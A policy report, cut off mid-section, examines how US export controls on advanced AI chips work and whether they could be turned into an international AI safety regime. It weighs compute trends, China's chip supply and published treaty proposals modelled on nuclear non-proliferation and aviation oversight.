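# Repurposing national-security chip controls into a global AI safety regime

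## How American chip export controls work and whom they target

American export controls on advanced AI chips require sellers to get the US government's permission before sending the most powerful processors, or computers that contain them, to certain countries and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides whether to grant permission and investigates violations. BIS introduced the controls in October 2022 to keep computing power away from China's military, and has rewritten them several times since.

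The controls amount to a denial regime, a system that keeps a technology from named countries or users because of who they are. Several published plans would use the same supply chain and legal tools to create a conditional-access regime, in which any buyer, including American and allied companies, could have the chips provided it met stated conditions on the safety of the AI it builds. How far the existing tools could serve that purpose depends on their details.

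### The chips and the companies that make them

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts the next fragment, adjusts every number slightly, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition that can be done at the same time, so developers use processors with thousands of small arithmetic units instead of the general-purpose chip in a laptop.

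Training a large AI model can take thousands of chips. In 2024 Meta published details of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters that it trained on about 15.6 trillion text fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per fragment, or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in this case. Nvidia's H100, then the standard data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. One H100 would therefore need about 3,000 years. Meta used some 16,000 of them, enough to do the work in a little over two months. Running a finished model also takes chips, because each fragment of each answer passes through the model's parameters, and a popular service answers millions of people at once. The computing power used for training and running models is called compute.

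Few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD, Google and Amazon design others. Almost all of these firms rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes, and on American production equipment and design software. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from two South Korean firms and one American one. Huawei designs AI chips in China, where factories make them with older equipment. The US government can restrict most of the world's supply through its authority over a handful of American companies and its influence over a few companies in allied countries.

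### The statute

The United States restricts exports under several laws, including the Arms Export Control Act for weapons and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). AI chips are "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs most of these goods.

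ECRA limits the purposes of export controls. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the government may use them only after fully considering the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary for one of two purposes. The first is to restrict exports of items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US national security. The second is to significantly further American foreign policy or fulfil declared international obligations. Another clause allows the government to use this authority only to further the policy objectives in that section. Neither purpose mentions safety in general, so a safety control would have to be justified on grounds of national security, foreign policy or an international commitment.

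The rest of the U.S. Code chapter *Export Control Reform* (2019) covers licensing, enforcement, penalties and procedure. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirement that American agencies propose a rule, take public comments and wait before it takes effect. BIS used this exemption for its October 2022 rule, taking comments while the rule was already in force.

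BIS exercises its powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Goods "subject to the EAR" remain so after they leave the United States. The regulations cover the first export, any later re-export from one foreign country to another, and a transfer to a new user or use within a foreign country. A data centre in Malaysia that resells its American chips to a neighbour may therefore need permission from the US government.

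### The control list and the 4,800 line

The regulations include the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of good a code. AI chips are entry 3A090, and computers that contain them are entry 4A090. Older entries that cover servers and some other products have sub-entries ending in ".z" for products that contain a chip above the limits.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the main measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

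TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. A manufacturer's published figure normally includes that doubling, so the calculation for the H100 is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the list's threshold of 4,800.

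The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is nearly the same at either length. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. The formula ignores the faster rate that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros.

A buyer could try to get round a limit on each chip by buying more chips, each one smaller. To close that route, BIS added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only parts made with advanced transistor designs). The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. The two measures together give these bands:

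| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips for video games and other uses outside data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. The 2023 rule created an exception that let sellers ship gaming chips above that line, and the data-centre chips in part b, to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection.

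All of these quantities describe the hardware's theoretical maximum performance. A chip has the same TPP whether it is used to screen for tumours or to design missiles, and the list includes no measure of the model that a buyer trains.

### Countries, licences and review policy

Whether a listed item is restricted depends on its destination, and the regulations sort countries into groups for this purpose. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, such as Vietnam, and group D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and partners such as Japan and Germany. Since the 2023 rule took effect, the basic requirement for entry 3A090 has applied to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also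 in A:5 or A:6.

A seller needs a licence to sell to a covered destination. The licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a given transaction, and it may carry conditions. BIS publishes its policy for reviewing applications so that applicants know what to expect. In 2023 it set a presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and a presumption of approval for most of the other covered destinations. The presumption of denial also applies to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China, wherever the company wants delivery.

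Other lists name particular customers. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom sellers may not ship specified goods without a licence. These often include goods that anyone else could buy freely. The first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. BIS had added four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were being used for nuclear weapons work, and later additions had ties to military computing. A listed firm can try to avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended such restrictions to affiliates of listed firms. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register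 (2025).

### Reach beyond American exports

Most AI chips never pass through an American factory, so a rule on exports from the United States would miss many of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also apply to a foreign-made good if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC's factories use American equipment throughout. A chip that a Chinese company designs in Shanghai and TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence, even if it never enters the United States.

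The rule for advanced chips dates from October 2022 and tests both what the product is and where it is going. In January 2025, the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the destination test to the whole world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it withdrew most of the 2025 text in November 2026. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over the chip everywhere, but whether the seller needs a licence still depends on the destination, the customer and the use.

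The regulations also cover the sharing of knowledge and the work of Americans abroad. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. In principle, an American chip company could need a licence to show blueprints to its own Chinese engineer in California. The 2022 and 2023 rules exclude deemed exports from the new licence requirement for AI chips. In 2023, BIS asked companies what would happen if it removed the exclusion and how much they relied on foreign staff to stay ahead. Under a different provision, Americans abroad need a licence to support production of the most advanced semiconductors in China, even if they cannot tell what the products are for.

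BIS can also require a single company to obtain a licence for specified items or customers by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without publishing a rule. In August 2022, about six weeks before the first chip rule, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain licences for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia.

Renting out a chip raises a different problem, because only data crosses a border. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was outside the EAR, and repeated the advice in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips located in a third country even if it could not import them. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals for large volumes of compute.

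### What the controls are for

The official aim of the October 2022 controls was to hold back China's military modernisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous military systems, and to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited China's surveillance of its citizens. Most applications to ship the listed chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The United States imposed the chip control unilaterally, but BIS committed to replacing it with a multilateral one if the relevant international export control body adopted its own.

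When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the chip controls in October 2023, they still targeted China and did not become general rules for AI. BIS said the changes protected the United States by "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, so BIS extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries. It worried about those countries mainly as routes into China, which is why licence applications for many of them had a presumption of approval.

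One passage in the 2023 text nevertheless points towards such a system. BIS said it was concerned about large "dual-use" models, which have civilian uses but could also help with weapons or cyber attacks, and it invited proposals for chips that could not be used to train them. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI processors that could exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. A buyer could train small and medium models on it, and BIS could exempt it from the list. Access would then have depended more on the product's technical properties and less on the buyer's nationality. The rule itself granted no such exemption.

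Since then, both the aim of the controls and the area they cover have changed more than once. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but it never enforced the rule. A year later, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of some chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November 2026, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as diversion risks, but exempted buyers headquartered in the United States. The latest stated purpose of the controls, given in the same document, is to undermine the ability of companies from countries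 of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

That purpose is broader than the 2022 one. The earlier text connects chips to weapons, military planning and surveillance, while the later one treats a Chinese company's training of an advanced model as a threat in itself. Morrison Foerster describes the whole series of controls since 2022 even more broadly, as an effort to limit Chinese companies' compute for both civilian and military AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule more modestly, as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipment. On either account, the danger depends on who holds the model, whereas a safety regime would also have to address dangerous models held by American companies.

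### From order to licence decision

Suppose a cloud company in Riyadh orders servers with 1,000 H100 chips from a manufacturer in California. The manufacturer first classifies the goods, then checks the destination. The chips have a TPP of about 15,800, which puts them well inside part a of entry 3A090, and the servers fall under 4A090 or a ".z" entry. Saudi Arabia is in group D:4 and in neither of the two partner groups, so the sale needs a licence.

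The manufacturer then checks the customer against the Entity List and the other lists of restricted parties, and finds out where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. It must also consider how the goods will be used. BIS publishes "red flags" that a seller has to resolve before going ahead, such as a customer whose stated purpose does not fit the goods. Separate prohibitions cover weapons programmes and military intelligence, and since November 2026 the seller has to consider whether the data centre will supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

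With this information the manufacturer applies through BIS's online system, describing the goods, their quantity and value, everyone involved in the transaction, and the end use. BIS estimates that filling in the form takes 29.4 minutes on average, excluding the time needed to collect the information. The application then goes to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to give their views. If they disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and, in theory, as far as the President. BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or return it without a decision. Under the 2023 policy, an application for this buyer would start with a presumption of approval. After approval, the manufacturer puts the control list codes on the invoice, reports the shipment in the government's export filing system, and keeps the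 records for five years.

A seller ordinarily needs no licence to ship the same servers to a Japanese company in Tokyo. If the Tokyo company has a parent in Shanghai, the seller needs a licence and should expect a refusal, even if the building, the chips and the planned model are the same.

In an ordinary licence application, BIS asks who will have the chips, where, and for what end use. It does not ask whether the buyer will test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it or let outsiders examine the results, or how it will protect the weights from theft. An American developer that buys American chips for a data centre in Texas does not apply for a licence, whatever its safety practices.

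Even the far more demanding terms for H200-class sales to China follow this pattern. Applicants must show that American customers will still have enough supply and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's American sales. The consignee must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The terms in the Federal Register also require the chips themselves to be tested before each shipment leaves the United States.

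## The case for reusing chip controls for AI safety, premise by premise

A denial regime, like today's chip controls, and a conditional-access regime, which would hold every buyer to the same safety conditions, differ on six points:

| | Denial regime | Conditional-access regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Sellers dealing with listed countries and customers | Every large user of compute |
| What triggers a duty | The buyer's location, headquarters or name | The amount of compute, or what the model can do |
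| What the duty is | To get permission, which the state may refuse | To meet safety conditions, such as testing a model before release |
| Who checks | The controlling state's export agency | An inspector that all participants accept |
| What happens on breach | Fines or prison for the seller, blacklisting for the buyer | Loss of access to chips until the user complies |
| Whether the controlling state binds itself | No | Yes |

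An early proposal in the magazine Asterisk shows how such conditions might work. A registry would record the owner of every advanced chip and update the entry at each sale. Anyone with a large number of chips would register a training run before starting it, describing the planned model, the previous model's safety test results and the tests the new one would undergo. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that, before letting a developer use their chips, companies that rent out compute would confirm that the developer had given notice.

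The two kinds of regime can overlap. A conditional-access regime must also be able to deny chips to users who break its conditions. Some buyers may also be unable to meet the conditions. The UN board's version would restrict large-scale compute to certified developers from participating countries, so even a careful company would get none if its government didn't participate.

### Four orders for 50,000 chips

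If four companies each ordered 50,000 H100 chips and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, each company could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in about 22 days.

An American frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current level, can put the chips in a Texas data centre without an export licence. Under conditional access, it would have to register the chips, report its training runs and submit its models for testing.

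A British firm with no Chinese parent doesn't ordinarily need a licence either. A conditional-access regime would give it the same duties as the American developer. If Washington exempted its own companies, the British firm would bear costs that its main competitors did not.

A data centre in Abu Dhabi does need a licence. A 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates provides for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. This order would take up a tenth of one year's supply. CNAS wanted such deals to include safeguards that would stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute. Under conditional access, the data centre would instead face the same safety conditions as the developer in Texas.

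Under current export controls, the Chinese company can't expect a licence for Nvidia's newest chips. It might get one for the older H200, since the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms by May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Under conditional access, it could buy the newest chips on the same terms as everyone else. That would require the United States to sell its best hardware to its main rival and China to let inspectors into its data centres.

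### The argument for reuse

The argument for building a safety regime out of the chip controls has five premises:

1. Dangerous AI takes a large amount of compute to build.
2. Governments can detect, count and withhold compute.
3. A few allied states hold most of the supply.
4. Those states already run export controls on it.
5. The controls can carry safety conditions.

Supporters conclude from these premises that building on the existing controls is the quickest way to create a safety regime. The alternative is to negotiate a treaty, write new laws and set up new agencies while AI continues to advance. Several published plans rely on some version of this reasoning.

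The first three premises depend on technology and industry, and there is a good deal of evidence on each. Someone could accept all three and still reject the conclusion, because a good point of control is no use if the existing legal framework does not fit it. The following sections cover premises 4 and 5, which concern that framework and the governments behind it.

### Premise 1: dangerous AI takes a large amount of compute

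The compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade, according to the UN board. Algorithms have also improved over that period, and CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months.

If both trends continue for two years, the largest training runs will grow 16-fold, while the compute needed to match one of today's models will fall to an eighth. A model that takes 50,000 chips now would take about 6,250 after two years and fewer than 800 after four, even if the chips did not improve.

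Critics of the controls point to the falling cost of building capable models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because developers can improve models through better algorithms and more efficient ways of running them. It also argues that smaller models become more valuable as businesses adopt them for specific tasks. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. Chatham House still proposes compute thresholds as one layer of control, alongside limits on how people may use finished models and checks on who can access them through the cloud.

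CNAS had already answered the efficiency argument in 2025. A country with more compute can train the most advanced systems, serve them to more users and run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Efficiency gains also help the leader. If two laboratories use the same algorithm, the one with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute.

The record so far mostly supports CNAS on which country leads. On an index of model capability from the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Stanford HAI (2026) found a much smaller gap in ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In its March 2026 figures, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 points and Alibaba's scored 1,449. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the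 American model about 58% of the time. However, votes on everyday answers are a weak guide to dangerous abilities.

American and British government testers measured one such ability, skill at cyber attacks, in Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot described the model as comparable to the best American ones. On one test, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A shortage of compute is one likely reason for the gap, but differences in data or training methods could also explain it.

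Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) made a different case against strict controls, arguing that AI progress had plateaued, so denying China the best chips would achieve little and shut American firms out of a large market. Models have improved rapidly since then, which removes the main support for that view.

A seven-month lead matters a great deal to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but safety depends more on how long a dangerous ability stays limited to the few developers who can afford the first training run. Falling costs would take years to bring a model trained on 50,000 chips within reach of a user with a few hundred, while releasing the model's weights can do it in a day. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download less than two weeks after launch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'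 *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up about 1.4 trillion bytes, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight H200s each. A rule aimed at orders of 50,000 chips would not cover a user with only those 16.

Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Premise 1 therefore holds for whoever first builds a dangerous model, but much less well for those who come later. Controlling compute would give governments time to test the model and prepare defences, but this could be as little as a few months if any capable developer outside the regime published its weights.

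### Premise 2: governments can detect, count and withhold compute

Compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. People can easily copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects housed in large data centres. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, according to Asterisk, and each chip already carries a unique number that is relatively hard to remove.

One possible way round this is to spread the training over many small sites. Asterisk calculated that 10,000 laptops working for a month could supply the compute used to train GPT-3, a 2020 model. The laptops would cost $24 million, while data-centre chips could do the same job for less than $1 million. Llama 3.1 took roughly 120 times as much compute, so it would need about 1.2 million laptops, and more in practice because the connections between them would be slow. Linking several ordinary data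 centres is more practical, and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that China is reportedly doing so already. The paper also suggests that China could disguise a large cluster's power use by putting the cluster in an aluminium smelter, though it gives no example of a hidden site.

Counting a whole country's compute has proved much harder than spotting a large data centre. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to add up every source of China's compute. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100.

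| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used over a network | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. A separate estimate, based on how much compute China's models would need, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged smuggling scheme worth $2.6 billion.

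Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China a much smaller share, just over 5%, because it leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and those of Huawei's Chinese competitors. The categories that Epoch includes come to about 6% of the world total in ChinaTalk's count, so the two broadly agree on the chips they both cover. Most of the uncertainty is in the smuggled and rented chips, which make up slightly more than half of ChinaTalk's total.

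Denying licences causes some of that uncertainty, because a buyer that can't get one has a strong reason to hide its chips. Under conditional access, a buyer willing to accept the conditions could declare its chips and keep buying more, but the regime would still have to find the buyers that refused.

A government can withhold new chips but can't easily recover those already shipped. This limit matters less because production is growing so fast that one year's sales can exceed all earlier sales combined. Epoch AI estimates that the leading designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the start of 2026, and that Nvidia alone will ship another 23 million during the year.

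Prices in China suggest that the restrictions are making chips scarcer there, though Beijing has also caused some of the scarcity. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

### Premise 3: a few allied states hold most of the supply

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. Five American companies own over 70% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google alone has about a quarter. A safety regime could reach most of the world's compute by binding those five firms.

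China is the main challenge to this premise. Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute before the controls began, according to Epoch AI. By early 2026, Huawei had replaced Nvidia as the country's largest source. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Since each Ascend is much weaker, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 but also arrived at 4%, and it expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027.

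The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before American controls on this memory took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's Ascend chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower type, which limits the tasks they do well. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it gave all of its advanced production lines to them. This higher estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's, because a processor without suitable memory is of little use for training large models.

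Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

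Those shares show that China will probably stay well behind in total compute until 2030, but it may still be able to train a dangerous model. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output alone would equal 17 clusters of 50,000 H100s. CSIS argues that total compute matters less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips in one place. It judged that China could already match a training cluster of 100,000 processors and might keep up as American clusters grew several times larger, but would fall behind once a single model needed millions of processors.

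Chinese developers cannot always train a model on the domestic chips they have. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after engineers sent by Huawei could not complete a training run. But Brookings says that another Chinese company, Zhipu, built GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips, with coding abilities similar to those of leading American products. Allied suppliers cannot block a model trained that way by withholding a licence, and as training becomes more efficient, the same chips will be enough to train more capable models.

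The controls may have hastened this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that they coincided with faster Chinese chip production, although the timing alone does not prove they caused it. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and Epoch AI finds that American limits on memory and manufacturing equipment have slowed Huawei's progress and made it more expensive.

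Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests how much bargaining power the allies have. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 of these chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so the stockpile's computing power equalled about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 chips. Officials had reportedly told firms that they could buy limited numbers for training but should favour Chinese chips for running finished models. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who saw the purchases as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China pursued self-sufficiency.

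Chinese companies want the chips, and a company facing tripled prices might accept safety conditions to get them. But the Chinese government has shown that it will hold back hundreds of thousands of useful chips to avoid depending on the United States, so an offer of chips in return for inspections would have to persuade the government as well as the companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Safety conditions that applied only to chips above the present limits would not cover these cards.

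## Published plans for a safety agreement built on chip supply

Several researchers have published detailed plans for how governments could attach safety conditions to the supply of AI chips. Three plans from 2023 and 2024 would let companies keep building more capable models under common rules, while two from 2025 would cap or halt that work. Most of the plans borrow from the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

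### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five states that already had nuclear weapons, and the rest promise never to acquire any. In return, they can get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as power stations and medical isotopes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that they keep the promise. Its inspectors visit declared sites, count nuclear material, take samples and watch the sites through cameras. The agency can refer breaches to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

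Article III of the treaty makes nuclear exports conditional on these inspections. A party may not export nuclear material, or the equipment to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards (the agency's accounting rules and inspections) cover the material.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar rule for AI chips. An International AI Agency would take the place of the IAEA, and a Secure Chips Agreement would take the place of the NPT. Parties to the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant with its safety standards. A state that later met the standards could start buying the chips.

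Chips suit supply controls better than nuclear goods do in some respects. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the main nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a state that broke the rules could not compete for long using stockpiled chips. That would deter a government that wanted to stay at the frontier, but it would do less to stop one that only wanted to match today's best models, because old chips can still train models that capable.

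### Common rules for continued development

An agreement that withholds chips as a penalty also needs rules to enforce. Belfield expects national governments to write these rules in stages. At first, a developer planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1, would have to notify its government. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might have to wait for approval. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and regulators could stop a company from releasing a model that failed its safety tests.

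The international agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It would first check whether companies had published the safety documents they promised, then monitor data centres remotely, and finally send auditors. Belfield warns that this could take many years, since the IAEA did not agree its model terms for inspections until 13 years after it was founded. A registry of chips would develop alongside the agency, beginning with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The parties would wait until the last stage to cut off states that stayed outside.

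*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a broader agreement. Its title refers to "Atoms for Peace," the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out the ideas behind the IAEA. Each member would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI with other members, and helping to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The domestic rules would be narrow. Testers would examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, and if they found none in a model, the agreement would not apply to it and each country could treat it as it liked.

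Benefit-sharing would compensate members for accepting the rules. The countries that gained most from AI would offer the others subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients, mostly in the Global South, to shape these terms from the start, because some of them feel that programmes like the IAEA's fell short. He also warns that a country might take the benefits, break the agreement and keep what it had received. Donors can switch off online access to a model, but they can't easily take back chips or copied weights, which a government hoping to build its own AI industry will want most.

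O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international regulator govern their AI companies directly, so a central body would agree on the standards and each member would write them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services and police. The other members could expel a member that failed to comply, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software.

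*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases its plan on aviation, shipping and banking instead of nuclear power. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how well governments supervise airlines and airports, and other countries can refuse flights from a state that falls short. The proposed International AI Organization would do the same for AI, certifying countries and leaving national regulators to oversee companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's plan would instead certify developers directly.

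Trager and colleagues sketch a plan in which a country would have to license three activities to be certified: training models with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations; running a company that uses large amounts of compute for training; and operating a data centre with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips. Licensed data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues think international trade law would probably allow these restrictions as long as they are not disguised protectionism, because it has exceptions for safety and national security.

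An optional clause would require every certified country to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishment is costly and each hopes another will do it. If the restrictions applied automatically, a government would need political effort to lift them. But one large market could leave and prompt others to follow.

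Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' anti-money-laundering laws. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This suggests that outside assessment can get governments to change their laws, though Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. Similarly, an AI agreement could certify more and more countries with little evidence of whether their developers' models were any safer.

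The plans also differ on who should inspect companies. Belfield would eventually send international auditors into data centres. Trager and colleagues fear that inspectors at the leading laboratories could learn their training methods and pass them to rivals, so they leave inspections to home governments. Small states could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them. There is a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to give training after a 2016 audit. Without foreign inspectors, other countries have to trust a government to be strict with its own most valuable companies.

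### Plans to cap or halt frontier development

All three of these plans assume that testers can tell whether a model is safe enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They think nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to ensure that an AI far more capable than people would reliably act on human values, so no standard could certify one as safe. O'Keefe partly agrees. He calls the content of safety standards an open question because the technical problems remain unsolved, but he would start by testing for specific dangers.

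Scher and colleagues would instead stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their draft agreement limits training as follows:

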